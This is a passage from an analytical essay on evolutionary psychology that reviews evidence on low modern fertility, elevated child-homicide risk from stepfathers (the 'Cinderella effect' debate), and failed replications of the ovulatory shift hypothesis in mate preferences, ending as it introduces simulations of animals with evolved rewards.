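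Findings from genealogies differ. Ohler cites work by Oded Galor and Marc Klemp, and by Hu, in which medium-sized families had the advantage in the long run. That would matter a good deal for the theory of family size, but it doesn't help much with Vining's puzzle, because a medium-sized family in a pre-industrial population had more than two children. The couples in Ohler's German sample averaged 5.2 births, of whom 3.6 survived childhood.

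### Itao's model of schooling and family size

Itao (2026), in *Two universal pathways in demographic transition*, offers one explanation for why parents have so few children, if they are not maximising descendants. Itao plotted birth rates against life expectancy for 237 countries and territories between 1800 and 2020, and found that once birth rates started to fall, most countries followed one of two curves. On the first, typical before 1950, annual births fall from 19 to 16 per 1,000 people as life expectancy rises from 70 to 80. On the second, typical since then, they fall from 21 to 12 over the same rise.

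To explain the difference, Itao supposes that parents have a fixed budget and want to maximise their children's total economic output.

1. A child who lives *e* years costs one unit a year to keep. Schooling takes up a fraction *p* of the child's life, and its cost rises exponentially with the number of years, *pe*. With a budget of 1, parents can afford this many children:

$$b = \frac{1}{e + c\,(\exp(\beta p e) - 1)}$$

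2. Each child works for the remaining (1 − *p*)*e* years, and schooling raises what the child produces in each of them. The total output of all the children is

$$f = b\,(1-p)\,e\,\bigl[1 + \alpha\,(\exp(\beta p e) - 1)\bigr]$$

3. Parents choose the *p* that makes *f* as large as possible.

Parents who wanted as many children as possible would maximise *b* instead. Under the formula, schooling only reduces *b*, so these parents would set *p* to zero.

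This example uses Itao's settings (α = 0.5, β = 0.1, *c* = 25), a life expectancy of 80, and 14 years of schooling, so *p* = 0.175. Since exp(1.4) ≈ 4.06, schooling adds 25 × 3.06 ≈ 76 to the cost of a child, nearly doubling it from 80 to 156. The child works for 66 years instead of 80, but produces 1 + 0.5 × 3.06 ≈ 2.53 times as much per year. The table compares families that could afford four children without schooling them.

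| Life expectancy | Schooling | Children | Output per child | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | None | 4 | 60 | 240 |
| 60 | 14 years | 1.8 | 116 | 205 |
| 80 | None | 4 | 80 | 320 |
| 80 | 14 years | 2.0 | 167 | 341 |

At a life expectancy of 80, parents gain 7% in total output by having half as many children and educating them. At a life expectancy of 60, they would lose 15% by doing the same, because the children would have too few working years to repay the cost.

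With these settings, schooling becomes worthwhile when life expectancy passes 70. The first year of schooling raises yearly output by about αβ, or 5%. It also takes a year away from work and requires about *c*β = 2.5 more years' worth of upkeep for the child, a total of 3.5/*e* of a lifetime. The gain exceeds this loss when 0.05 > 3.5/*e*, or *e* > 70. So a small improvement in health can switch parents from having many unschooled children to having a few educated ones. Itao gets the same sudden switch in a version where parents support a child only until age 20.

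The model resembles Kaplan's account, with economic output in place of status, but it isn't evidence for that account. Itao assumed that parents care about output partly because studies such as the Uppsala one had shown that they do not maximise fitness. Parents who cared only about having one very successful child would also have small families. The model does show that parents can end up with half the children they could afford without being confused or careless, simply by planning sensibly for a goal other than fitness.

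Itao also found that many poorer countries, including Iran and Kenya, joined the second curve as soon as their birth rates began to fall, whereas Sweden and Italy had followed the first curve before it. He suggests that the poorer countries had adopted schools, or attitudes to schooling, from Western countries. This looks like social learning, although a country can build schools that make education worthwhile without anyone copying a foreign idea of the right family size.

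Copying may also explain why birth rates are now falling fastest among women with little education. In Uppsala, such women would have had the least to gain from small families. In one model that Colleran describes, a preference for small families starts in educated groups and spreads to neighbours with less and less education. But Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that none of the usual explanations, including changing social norms, accounts for the worldwide pattern. They suggest, in what they admit is speculation, that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have no children at all.

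### Whether selection will raise birth rates

If people with large families leave more descendants, and their children tend to have large families too, selection should be pushing birth rates up. Stulp and colleagues reject the popular belief that medicine has ended natural selection. Selection requires only that some people have more children than others for partly genetic reasons, which can happen even when every child survives. Genes may even account for more of the variation in family size than they used to, because people's circumstances differ less. Studies have found signs of selection for having a first child earlier, for example. But these studies mostly count children rather than examine genes, so they don't establish that the population is changing genetically.

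Whether large families become more common depends on how reliably children take after their parents. Suppose a tenth of couples have three children and the rest average 1.5. If all children follow their parents' pattern and marry someone who does the same, large-family couples will make up 18% of the next generation, then 31%, 47% and 64%. The average will rise from 1.65 children to about 2.5 in four generations. But if half the children of large families follow the majority's pattern instead, the large-family share will fall to 9% in the first generation and keep falling.

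In models by Martin Kolk and colleagues, which Colleran reviews, large families always took over in the end if children faithfully inherited their parents' preferences. Birth rates could stay low if children could pick up other preferences and new ways of life that favour small families kept appearing. Groups such as the Old Order Anabaptists in the United States, who have many children and keep apart from their neighbours, are closer to the first case, while most people are probably closer to the second.

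So far there is no sign of a lasting recovery in fertility. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) looks at 55 countries and territories whose fertility rates were below 1.5 by 2006. In 40 of them the rate later rose by at least 0.2, but 32 of those 40 have since dropped back below 1.5. Annual rates can mislead, because they fall when women postpone having children and recover when the postponement slows. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) avoids this problem by counting the children women have over their whole lives. Where that number has fallen low, it has not risen again. South Korea's recent increase is much too fast to be caused by selection, and officials there credit more marriages, more people in their thirties and more favourable attitudes to having children.

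These figures cover too few generations to rule out a slow genetic change. But even if selection eventually raises birth rates, this would not support the as-if reading for people alive now, because selection can favour larger families only while most people have fewer children than would maximise their fitness. Selection would also spread whatever traits lead to more births, such as a stronger longing for babies or a dislike of contraceptives, and these need not include any interest in descendants as such.

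### Wanting children and wanting fitness

Most people want children. In a 2024 government survey, South Koreans' ideal number of children averaged 1.89, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea's birthrate, the world's lowest, rises again*. Anyone who wants a child literally wants to leave a descendant, so in this weak sense fitness is a motive for many people.

Someone who wanted to maximise their fitness would have no reason to stop at two children in a country where a third would almost certainly survive. A man who wanted this would donate sperm as often as clinics let him, and would be pleased to hear that strangers were bringing up his children. A couple who wanted it would gain nothing by adopting. Most people feel differently about family size, sperm donation and adoption, which suggests that they want to bring up and love a few children. That desire reliably led to descendants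 among their ancestors, so it is a proxy for fitness, like the taste for sugar.

Even the desire for children often loses out to other goals. South Koreans' ideal number of children averages 1.89, more than twice the country's fertility rate. Some of the gap arises because women are having children later, at 33 on average for a first child, which lowers the annual rate. Much of the rest presumably comes from housing costs, careers and the difficulty of finding a partner. These are good reasons to have fewer children than one would like, but an agent that cared about fitness above all would give most of them little weight.

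Some people do hope for grandchildren or for someone to carry on the family name. Stulp and colleagues doubt that such thinking ahead goes very far, because people do not look five generations ahead when they decide whether to have a child, and could not work out the consequences if they tried. For people born in Uppsala in the 1920s, however, the answer would have been simple. Having as many children as they could would have given them the most great-grandchildren, but they had 1.7 children on average.

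## Violence against stepchildren

Parents with only one or two children still spend heavily on them for two decades, and few expect repayment. Evolutionary psychologists explain this devotion as an adaptation, and some have predicted from it that stepparents are more likely than genetic parents to harm a child. The test of this prediction, which compares how often each group kills young children, is the best-known statistical test in evolutionary psychology. Daly and Wilson, who deny that fitness is anyone's overriding goal, began the work around 1980, and researchers have argued about it ever since.

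### Why parental care should discriminate

Daly and Wilson, in *The "Cinderella effect"*, summarise their reasoning and evidence. The argument goes roughly like this.

1. Raising a child costs food, time and risk that a parent could have spent on other offspring.
2. Parents who spent these on any child at hand would have left fewer descendants than parents who favoured their own. Selection should therefore have made parental care discriminating.
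3. The mechanism is love for particular children, which makes years of unrepaid effort tolerable.
4. Stepparents will, on average, feel less of this love for a stepchild than parents feel for their own child.
5. Lapses of care, from stinginess to violence, should therefore be more common among stepparents, even after allowing for poverty and other risks.

Stepparents do care for stepchildren. Daly and Wilson explain this as mating effort, meaning that a stepparent helps with the children as part of winning and keeping their mother or father. Some birds also feed a new mate's chicks, probably for the same reason.

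Killing stepchildren is an adaptation in some other species, but Daly and Wilson do not claim that it is one in humans. When a male Hanuman langur takes over a troop of females, he often kills the nursing infants, and their mothers become fertile again sooner. In *Sexual Selection and the Treatment of Predecessors' Progeny by Replacement Mates*, Daly and Perry (2022) deny that anything similar explains human killings. These are rare, they expose the killer to revenge or prison, and they often follow weeks of assaults that injure the child and so make the child harder to raise. Daly and Perry treat them as a harmful by-product of a mechanism that usually benefits the person who has it. The theory therefore relies on the past-cause reading, and the killings count against the as-if reading, because a man who was maximising his fitness would hardly ever kill a stepchild.

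The prediction came before researchers on child abuse had compared stepparents with genetic parents. But it isn't unique to evolutionary theory. Anyone who knew the story of Cinderella might have made it, as Daly and Wilson more or less admit.

### Canadian and American data

The most thorough figures are Canadian. In *An assessment of some proposed exceptions to the phenomenon of nepotistic discrimination*, Daly and Wilson (2001) counted killings of children under five in the national police archive for 1974–1990, and used censuses and household surveys to estimate how many children lived with each kind of father. The table covers fatal beatings by men who were married to the child's mother or living with her.

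| | Children beaten to death | Deaths per million children per year |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic fathers, married | 48 | 1.8 |
| Genetic fathers, unmarried | 26 | 30.6 |
| Stepfathers, married | 6 | 70.6 |
| Stepfathers, unmarried | 49 | 576.5 |
| All genetic fathers | 74 | 2.6 |
| All stepfathers | 55 | 321.6 |

The rate for stepfathers was over 120 times the rate for genetic fathers, but only about 1 in 3,100 young children living with a stepfather died this way in a given year. A child who lived with a stepfather throughout its first five years would have had roughly a 1 in 600 chance of dying this way, compared with 1 in 77,000 for a child living with its genetic father. Genetic fathers killed more children in total because very few young children have stepfathers.

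The overall ratio also reflects differences in marital status. Half the stepfathers were unmarried, compared with 3% of the genetic fathers, and unmarried men of both kinds killed far more often than married men. The ratio is about 40 among married men, though this rests on only six deaths, and about 19 among unmarried men. Daly and Wilson suggest that men often avoid marrying because they don't want full responsibility for another man's child. If so, comparing only men of the same marital status removes part of the effect Daly and Wilson are trying to measure.

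The difference is smaller for non-fatal abuse, but still large. *Child Abuse and Other Risks of Not Living with Both Parents* (Daly and Wilson, 1985) compared abuse cases in Hamilton, Ontario, with a telephone survey of local households. Preschool children with a stepparent were 40 times more likely to become abuse cases than those with two genetic parents. The ratio fell to about 19 for children aged five to ten and 10 for older children.

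Estimates for the United States vary with the source. In an archive of abuse reports from 1976, 43% of the 279 children who died of physical abuse lived with a stepparent, which implies a risk about 100 times higher than for children living with genetic parents. *Methods of Filicide* (Weekes-Shackelford and Shackelford, 2004) used FBI homicide records and found that stepfathers beat 55.9 young children per million to death each year, ten times the rate for genetic fathers (5.6). Daly and Wilson think this ratio is much too low, because the FBI told police to record a mother's live-in boyfriend as unrelated to the child.

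If stepparents' weaker feelings for their stepchildren explain the killings, milder signs of those feelings should be common, and studies have found such signs. American families with the same income spend less on food, medical care and higher education for stepchildren than for genetic children. Hadza stepfathers look after their stepchildren in camp but, unlike genetic fathers, never play with them. In interviews with successful middle-class American stepfamilies, 53% of stepfathers and 25% of stepmothers reported having any "parental feeling" for their stepchildren.

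### Buller and biased records

Buller argued in 2005 that officials are more likely to record abuse when a stepparent is responsible, and that this bias could explain all the evidence. Daly and Wilson's strongest argument against this, in *Reply to David Buller*, concerns killings. If Canadian genetic fathers had killed at the same rate as stepfathers but usually escaped detection, they would have beaten about 535 young children to death each year, compared with the roughly four known to police. Fewer than 400 Canadian children under five died each year from all causes other than disease and congenital abnormality, so bias could not explain the whole difference in recorded killings.

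Buller relied heavily on a Colorado study in which a panel re-examined children's deaths. Death records had listed maltreatment in 43% of the deaths that the panel blamed on parents and 86% of those it blamed on unrelated people, including mothers' boyfriends. The records were twice as likely to list maltreatment when the killer was unrelated. Buller described the difference as eightfold, which is the odds ratio (86/14 divided by 43/57, or 8.1). Correcting for a twofold bias would reduce the Canadian ratio from about 120 to about 60. Even after a similar review in Missouri had found missed cases, the identified killers of children under five included 15 live-in stepfathers and 11 genetic fathers.

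Records of non-fatal abuse are more prone to bias, since neighbours and social workers have to notice the abuse and decide to report it. Surveys of children avoid that problem. In two primary schools in Seoul, 40% of children with a stepparent said they had been severely beaten at home, compared with 7% of those with both genetic parents. Children may also answer inaccurately, but many answers would have to be false to produce a gap that size.

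Buller also argues more generally, in Scientific American's *Evolution of the Mind*, that evolutionary psychologists' evidence looks compelling mainly because they have not tested good alternative explanations. This objection is stronger, because stepfathers differ from genetic fathers in more than relatedness.

### The Swedish figures

In 2000 the biologist Hans Temrin and two colleagues reported that Swedish stepchildren faced no extra risk of being killed. But they had compared the victims, who were mostly very young, with all children up to age 15, who are much more likely to have a stepparent. Daly and Wilson redid the calculation for ages one to four. Genetic parents had killed 53 of these children and stepparents four. Steprelationships made up 0.89% of the parent-child pairs in the population, so if the risk were equal, stepparents would have been expected to commit about 0.5 of these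 killings. The corrected rates were 31.7 per million for stepparents and 3.8 for genetic parents, a ratio of 8.4. With only four killings by stepparents, the ratio is very uncertain, but the original finding of no extra risk was wrong.

In *Paternal Filicide in Sweden* (2024), Temrin himself found that stepchildren were overrepresented among children killed by fathers, compared with children living with both biological parents, and that the difference was larger among the youngest. But children of single biological fathers and of biological fathers who lived elsewhere were also overrepresented, which relatedness cannot explain. Fewer than a fifth of the killings arose from a conflict with the child.

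Many killings by genetic parents are part of a suicide. Nordlund and Temrin, in *Do Characteristics of Parental Child Homicide in Sweden fit Evolutionary Predictions?*, found that 38% of the genetic parents who killed a child then killed themselves, but none of the stepparents did. They concluded that an evolutionary model had limited explanatory value. That seems right for parental killings as a whole, since Daly and Wilson's theory explains little about killings by despairing parents. The theory better explains angry assaults, and the difference in suicides fits Daly and Wilson's view that stepfathers more often kill out of resentment.

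### The British figures

Nobes, Panagiotaki and Russell Jonsson (2018), in *Child homicides by stepfathers*, repeated Daly and Wilson's British study with killings from 2000–2015. They noticed that police sometimes record a mother's casual boyfriend as a stepfather even if he lives elsewhere, whereas household surveys count only men who live with the child. Comparing police records with these surveys exaggerates the risk from stepfathers, so they removed men not known to live with the child. They then adjusted for the man's age.

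| Killings of children under five | Stepfathers' risk relative to genetic fathers' |
|---|---|
| All recorded fathers and stepfathers | 16 |
| Only men living with the child | 11 |
| Only men living with the child, adjusted for age | 6 |

The last two figures are based on 66 killings, 11 of them by stepfathers, and the final ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 12. Nobes and colleagues found no extra risk from live-in stepfathers for children aged five and over, but there were only three such killings, too few to rule out a threefold difference.

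In *"Cinderella Effects" in Lethal Child Abuse Are Genuine and Large* (2022), Daly calls the new data useful but insists that in several countries, including Britain, stepfathers are at least 100 times as likely as genetic fathers to fatally batter a baby. In *Daly and colleagues have overestimated the magnitude of the "Cinderella effect"* (2023), Nobes agrees that young stepchildren are at increased risk, but thinks that other differences between the men probably explain most or all of it.

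Part of this disagreement is over which killings to count. Daly's figure is for beatings and shakings, while the British table covers killings by any method. Counting only beatings would give an unadjusted ratio of over 30. The estimated number of stepfathers in the population matters just as much. Daly and Wilson first used an estimate that 5% of young British children had a stepfather and later lowered this to under 1%, while Nobes and colleagues found 1.8% in more recent surveys of two-parent families. If 1.8% also held for 1977–1990, when 117 genetic fathers and 103 stepfathers beat young children to death, the ratio for those years was about 49.

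Daly and Wilson point out that no theory predicts a ratio of constant size. A true ratio of six would therefore not count against the theory, but a ratio of 100 would not support it any better. The size of the ratio matters less than whether any excess remains when researchers compare stepfathers with otherwise similar genetic fathers.

### Poverty, young fathers, earlier violence and late bonding

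Poverty looks like the weakest alternative explanation. It raises the risk of abuse, but Daly and Wilson found that Canadian and American stepfamilies were little or no poorer than others. Youth matters much more, since adjusting for it nearly halved the British ratio. Earlier violence could also matter. Among Canadian men who had killed a child, stepfathers averaged 13.4 on a scale of past offending, compared with 3.7 for genetic fathers. But this comparison covers only killers, so it doesn't show how much more violent stepfathers are in general.

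Nobes and colleagues suggest another explanation, that any man is most dangerous to a child in his first year with it, before he has formed a bond. For a genetic father, that year is usually the child's first year of life, but a stepfather may arrive when the child is any age. In their data, genetic fathers killed 111 children in the first year of life and 22 in the second, while stepfathers killed 11 in the first and 21 in the second.

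Late bonding alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. Stepfathers were about 1.5% of the men living with one-year-olds, so their 21 killings give a rate roughly 12 times that of genetic fathers in the child's first year, when those fathers' relationships with the child were also new. The true figure is lower, because police counted some men who lived elsewhere as stepfathers and because stepfathers are younger, but these corrections would have to be very large to remove the difference.

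Comparing how a man treats a stepchild and his own child in the same home would help to separate these explanations. So would examining how a man treats a stepchild he has lived with since the child's birth.

| Explanation | Stepchild and own child of the same man | Stepfather present from birth |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty, youth or earlier violence | Similar risk | Risk still raised |
| Late bonding | Stepchild at greater risk | Risk not raised |
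| Weaker love for stepchildren | Stepchild at greater risk | Risk still raised |

Three North American studies looked at abusive households that contained both stepchildren and genetic children. In 38 of the 42 households, only the stepchildren suffered abuse. This is good evidence that poverty and a parent's youth or violent character do not fully explain the abuse, because they are the same for every child in the home. These factors may still determine whether a man attacks anyone, and his feelings may then determine whom he attacks.

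The main evidence on stepfathers present from birth comes from a village in Trinidad, where the anthropologist Mark Flinn observed how men behaved towards children. Stepfathers who had moved in during the pregnancy were more hostile than those who arrived later, and both groups were more hostile than genetic fathers. The difference between the two groups of stepfathers is the opposite of what late bonding predicts, but only a handful of men had moved in before the birth.

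Nobes, Panagiotaki and colleagues (2018) report in *Child Abuse By Stepparents* that differences such as the father's age explain stepfathers' higher rates of physical abuse in Colombian data. They also examined factors such as the man's stress and conflict between the parents. Daly and Wilson expect stepchildren to cause conflict between partners, and if they are right, adjusting for that conflict removes part of the effect of being a stepchild.

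A better study would start with the man's age, income, convictions and history of mental illness as they stood before he moved in. It would also record when he joined the household, and define "stepfather" in the same way for killers and for everyone else. National registers could supply much of this information. Because such killings are rare, researchers would probably have to pool data from several countries or study serious injuries as well.

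### Adoption by strangers

Couples who adopt a stranger's baby are unrelated to the child but may care for it almost from birth. Buller thought Daly and Wilson's theory predicted high rates of abuse in adoptive families. Daly and Wilson reply that it doesn't, because agencies screen adoptive parents, who also tend to be better off and have set out to become parents. They add that stepparents are an ancient feature of human life, whereas adoption by strangers is too recent for selection to have shaped a response to it.

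The points about screening and motivation are reasonable, but they mean that low rates of abuse in adoptive families cannot count as support for the theory. The point about novelty is weaker, because an adaptation-executer in a new situation still runs its old mechanisms. So proponents of the theory ought to specify which cues normally arouse parental love and whether an adopted baby provides them.

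Many adoptive parents love their children, so parental feeling cannot require genetic relatedness. Like sexual avoidance among kibbutz children, it must depend on cues, such as having given birth, having cared for the child from the start, or believing that the child is one's own. A man who wrongly thinks he is the father should therefore feel much as a genetic father does. The men counted as genetic fathers in the homicide statistics are only presumed to be genetically related to the children.

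Early caregiving is one of the cues that could explain adoptive parents' love, but the hostile stepfathers in Trinidad suggest that it is not always enough. Adoptive parents also differ from most stepparents in having sought a child rather than a partner. Researchers could separate the effect of early care from that of wanting a child by comparing children adopted as newborns with children adopted at three or four, where both groups of parents had passed the same screening. They could also study families with both an adopted child and a birth child, where the parents' income or character could not explain any difference in their feelings toward the two.

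## Mate preferences across the menstrual cycle

A woman can conceive only from about five days before ovulation through the day she ovulates. Evolutionary psychologists have predicted that women on those days are more attracted than usual to men who show signs of good genes, especially as partners for a brief affair. This is called the ovulatory shift hypothesis. Many small studies seemed to support it, and researchers widely cited the shift as evidence that selection had shaped human attraction. Larger studies have mostly failed to find the shift.

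### From good genes to a monthly shift

A man can improve his children's prospects through his genes and his care, but many women will not find a man who offers the best of both. In principle, a woman could form a lasting relationship with a reliable man and occasionally have sex with one of higher genetic quality. An affair can give her a child with better genes only on days when she can conceive, while the risk of losing her partner lasts all month. Selection should therefore have made women more attracted to signs of genetic quality near ovulation, mainly in short-term partners, but no more attracted to kindness or dependability.

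The full argument needs at least five assumptions:

1. Ancestral men differed in inherited quality by enough to affect how well their children survived or reproduced.
2. Visible traits, such as a masculine face or a symmetrical body, revealed those differences.
3. Men with these traits were worse or less available as long-term partners. Otherwise women should prefer them all month.
4. Women's attraction to such men near ovulation led to sex often enough, and to trouble with their partners rarely enough, to be worthwhile.
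5. Hormones could change women's attraction to these particular traits, and not just their interest in sex.

Proponents usually base the second assumption on the idea that testosterone makes men's faces more masculine but may weaken their immune systems, so that only men in good condition can develop a very masculine face and stay healthy. However, reviews have found no consistent link between testosterone and resistance to disease. Some proponents drop the fourth assumption and suggest that the shift is left over from an earlier species that did not form lasting pairs. Evidence that affairs harmed ancestral women would then not count against the hypothesis, though researchers could still test whether the shift exists.

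### Small samples and elastic windows

In *Women's Preferences for Male Behavioral Displays Change Across the Menstrual Cycle* (2004), the psychologist Steven Gangestad and colleagues had 237 women watch videotapes of men competing for a lunch date. Women in the fertile phase were more attracted to men with social presence. Other researchers reported shifts in preferences for masculine faces and deep voices, and for the smell of T-shirts that symmetrical men had worn. A 2008 review counted 18 findings on masculine traits, 16 of them statistically significant.

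That success rate is suspiciously high. Jones, Hahn and colleagues (2018) point out in *No Compelling Evidence that Preferences for Facial Masculinity Track Changes* that the studies that tested the same women repeatedly and found a shift in face preferences had an average of 40 participants. Suppose the true shift is 0.2 standard deviations, and a woman's scores in two sessions correlate at 0.5. A study of 40 women would then get a significant result only about a quarter of the time. If all 18 findings had come from such studies, four or five should have been significant. The significant results would also exaggerate the shift, because a sample of 40 has to show a difference of about 0.32 standard deviations to reach significance. A study would need about 200 women to have an 80% chance of detecting the true shift.

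Researchers also had a lot of freedom to decide which days to call fertile. In 1994 Peter Frost reported that women in the first 20 days of their cycle had a stronger preference for darker-skinned men than women later in the cycle. Wood, Kressel and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Meta-Analysis of Menstrual Cycle Effects on Women's Mate Preferences* (2014). When they used the first 19 days instead of the first 20, the difference was no longer significant (*p* = 0.28, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large 28% of the time). It was also not significant when they compared the six most fertile days with the rest (*p* = 0.51).

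### Two meta-analyses in 2014

Wood and colleagues' meta-analysis and one by Kelly Gildersleeve, Martie Haselton and Melissa Fales, both published in 2014, reached opposite conclusions. The latter found "robust" shifts in preferences. *Elusiveness of Menstrual Cycle Effects on Mate Preferences* (Wood and Carden, 2014) compared the two and found that they had 31 published articles in common.

Gildersleeve's team pooled 96 effects from 50 studies, treating symmetry, masculinity, dominance and several other traits as signs of the same underlying quality. They left out health, intelligence and social status because these could indicate either good genes or a good provider. Wood and colleagues used 58 reports and analysed each trait separately. The table gives the average increase in preference during the fertile phase, in standard deviations.

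| | Short-term partner | No relationship specified | Long-term partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gildersleeve's team, all signs of genetic quality | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Wood and colleagues, masculinity | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Wood and colleagues, dominance | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Wood and colleagues, symmetry | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.06 |

An increase of 0.21 would move an average woman to about the 58th percentile. In Gildersleeve's analysis, the increase was significant for short-term partners but not for long-term ones, as the hypothesis predicts. When Gildersleeve's team kept only the 68 effects they considered the best test, the short-term figure rose to 0.26. None of Wood's short-term figures was significant.

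Wood and Carden object that Gildersleeve's team used inconsistent rules for choosing effects, excluding "social status" but admitting "social respect and influence". This matters little, because the team had found that removing the second trait barely changed the averages. It matters more that ten published studies that only Wood's team had included showed an average shift of just 0.04.

Wood (2016) later described the findings of the two meta-analyses as highly similar. Of the 96 effects in Gildersleeve's sample, 35 were in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Seven effects were significant in the predicted direction and three in the opposite direction. If there were no shift, chance would produce two or three significant effects in each direction. Seven is somewhat more than that, which could mean either that a small shift exists or that researchers left unsuccessful results unpublished.

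Wood and colleagues found some evidence that studies finding no shift were less likely to be published. The average shift towards masculine men was 0.11 in published studies and −0.03 in unpublished ones. The reported shifts in preferences for masculinity and symmetry also shrank towards zero over the years. They were larger in studies that used a wider fertile window, and windows ranged from 3 to 15 days across studies. A window that is too wide counts women as fertile when they are not, which should make a real shift harder to detect. Wood and Carden, who found similar patterns in Gildersleeve's data, suspect that some researchers widened the window until they got a result.

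Defenders of the hypothesis replied that Wood and colleagues had no evidence that any particular researcher had done this. Researchers can also have honest reasons for using a wide window, because women ovulate on different days and most studies estimated the day from women's reports of their periods. Gildersleeve's team also based a defence on p-curves, which plot the distribution of the significant *p*-values in a set of studies. A real effect produces many values near zero, whereas trying different analyses until one works tends to produce values just under 0.05. The blog Replication Index disputes this defence in *why you should not trust p curve* (2024) and criticises researchers for often using p-curves to make doubtful results look credible. Harris, Pashler and Mickes (2014) had already pointed out that most recent attempts to repeat the original studies exactly had failed.

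### Larger studies with hormone tests

Reanalysing the same small studies was unlikely to settle the matter, so researchers ran larger ones. Jones and colleagues tested 584 women, most of them in at least five weekly sessions. In each session, a woman gave a saliva sample and saw ten pairs of men's faces, each pair showing a masculinised and a feminised version of the same face. She chose a face from each pair once for a short-term relationship and once for a long-term one.

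The main result came from the 351 women who were tested while not using hormonal contraception. Their preference for masculine faces did not change with their levels of estradiol, which is high near ovulation, or progesterone, which is low then (*p* > 0.38 for every effect). Women preferred masculine faces overall, and slightly more so for short-term relationships. If this preference rose with fertility, it should have been weaker in women on the contraceptive pill, which suppresses ovulation. It was slightly stronger in these women, at 0.47 compared with 0.35 on a scale from −3.5 to 3.5.

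Hostility to the hypothesis does not explain this result, because Benedict Jones and his co-author Lisa DeBruine had earlier defended cycle shifts against a critic, in Gildersleeve, DeBruine and colleagues' *Shifts in women's mate preferences across the ovulatory cycle*.

Julia Stern, Tanja Gerlach and Lars Penke ran a study much like the one from 2004. They had 157 women rate videos of 70 men talking to a woman, and used urine tests to detect ovulation. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. According to the University of Göttingen's *What women really want*, women rated men as more attractive when fertile, however the men behaved. Their preference for flirtatious or dominant men did not increase. For *A longitudinal evaluation of ovulatory cycle shifts in women's mate attraction*, another preregistered study, Stern, Kordsmeyer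 and Penke had 257 women rate men's bodies, women's bodies and objects in four sessions each. They found only weak evidence of any change near ovulation.

*Time perception of attractive male faces and voices* (2025) still describes a debate over whether mate preferences shift across the cycle, although it cites Jones's study as the largest of its kind and lists several others that found no shift.

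### Sexual desire and appetite

The evidence that women feel more sexual desire near ovulation is much better. James Roney and Zachary Simmons asked 43 women to keep daily diaries and give saliva samples for up to two cycles, and found that desire rose with estradiol and fell with progesterone (described in Gangestad and Dinh, 2022, *Women's Estrus and Extended Sexuality*). In data on about three million women, the probability of having sex was roughly 3–5% higher around ovulation than in the middle of the luteal phase, which follows ovulation. Ruben Arslan and colleagues analysed 26,000 diary entries and found that desire changed over the cycle but preferences for particular kinds of partner did not, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Women's Partner Choice*.

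Roney and Simmons attribute the rise in desire to hormones that regulate how much motivation goes to sex and how much to other needs, particularly food. Sex takes time and carries risks such as disease, so it is most worthwhile when it can lead to a child. Near ovulation, estradiol is high and progesterone low, which increases sexual motivation and reduces appetite. After ovulation the balance shifts back towards food. The hormones serve as a proxy for the chance of conceiving. Roney and Simmons's explanation does not refer to men's genes, and the mechanism can work without women judging whether one man would be a better father than another.

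The appetite half of this account has strong support in rats. *Ovarian Hormones Mediate Changes in Adaptive Choice and Motivation in Female Rats* explains that females eat less around ovulation. Removing their ovaries makes them eat more and gain weight, and giving them estradiol in cycles restores normal eating. The human evidence is weaker. *Relationships between Premenstrual Syndrome (PMS) and Diet Composition, Dietary Patterns* reports that women ate 87 to 500 more kilocalories in the luteal phase in some studies, while other studies found no significant change.

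Gangestad and Dinh do not think that an average rise in desire shows a general increase in sex drive, because hormones might increase desire only in certain circumstances or for certain men, and the average would still rise. They compare this to morning traffic, which on average flows into cities because of where and when people work, not because people generally prefer to be in cities at that hour. Their point about averages is fair, but the original hypothesis specified which men should become more attractive, and the large studies tested that prediction.

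### Power and measurement

Defenders can reasonably say that even the newer studies might miss a small shift. Stern, Gerlach and Penke had only 112 women with usable data for their main comparison, which is plenty to detect a moderate shift but perhaps too few to detect one of 0.15. Hormones are also hard to measure. A precise laboratory method detected estradiol in only 22% of that study's saliva samples, so the team had to use another test. Jones's weekly sessions were not timed to ovulation, so only about one in five would have fallen in the fertile window.

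These problems are less worrying because Jones's team used the same statistical models to study sexual desire and did find a link with progesterone. A shift in preferences may still exist, but it is probably smaller than the early studies suggested.

Preregistration did not end the arguments over analysis either. Gangestad and others reanalysed a preregistered study of preferences for men's bodies, making choices that they said followed from its published plan. In *No robust evidence for cycle shifts in preferences for men's bodies*, Stern et al. (2019) disagreed about what the plan implied. The study's seven possible measures of masculinity, including height, strength and shoulder-to-hip ratio, allowed several reasonable analyses, so Stern's team ran many and found no shift that held up across them.

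### How much one failure should count

The failure to find a shift is strong evidence against the ovulatory shift hypothesis but much weaker evidence against fitness reasoning in general. If each of the five assumptions had an independent 70% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 17%, so the prediction would probably fail even if the person making it reasoned well about selection. The failure also doesn't show which assumption is wrong. Jones and colleagues doubt the second, and suggest that masculine faces may mainly indicate how well a man competes with other men. The result is compatible with the past-cause reading, which does not require selection to have produced this particular mechanism.

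The simpler account of the rise in desire is also based on fitness, but its success is only weak evidence for the method, because evolutionary theorists have explained the opposite pattern too. In 1979 Symons argued that women's sexual arousal had become largely independent of their hormones, and within a few years several theorists had proposed reasons why selection would have favoured this.

An invented example shows how successes and failures could count for or against the method. Suppose a useful method gets 60% of its new predictions right, while guesswork gets 20%. Each failure then halves the odds that the method is useful, and each success triples them. Starting from even odds, two failures would leave a 20% chance that it is useful, and a success after that would raise the chance to 43%.

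Failures to find shifts in preferences for faces, bodies and behaviour should count as closer to one failure than three, because they test the same chain of assumptions. *No increased inbreeding avoidance during the ovulatory phase of the menstrual cycle* reports a more separate failure. It tested whether women avoid male relatives more when they are fertile and found that they don't. The raised risk to stepchildren counts as a modest success. Nobody can yet fairly tally the successes and failures of evolutionary psychology as a whole, because many failures remain unpublished. Wood and Carden counted at least 19 unpublished studies on cycle shifts alone.

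## Simulated animals with evolved rewards

People want food, warmth and status, and most want a few children, but hardly anyone wants as many descendants as possible. Selection could have given people that one desire and enough intelligence to work out how to satisfy it. Studying living animals does little to explain why it didn't, because nobody can rerun their evolution with different desires. With simulated animals, computer scientists can decide what counts as fitness, give the animals different desires, and see which desires lead to the highest fitness.

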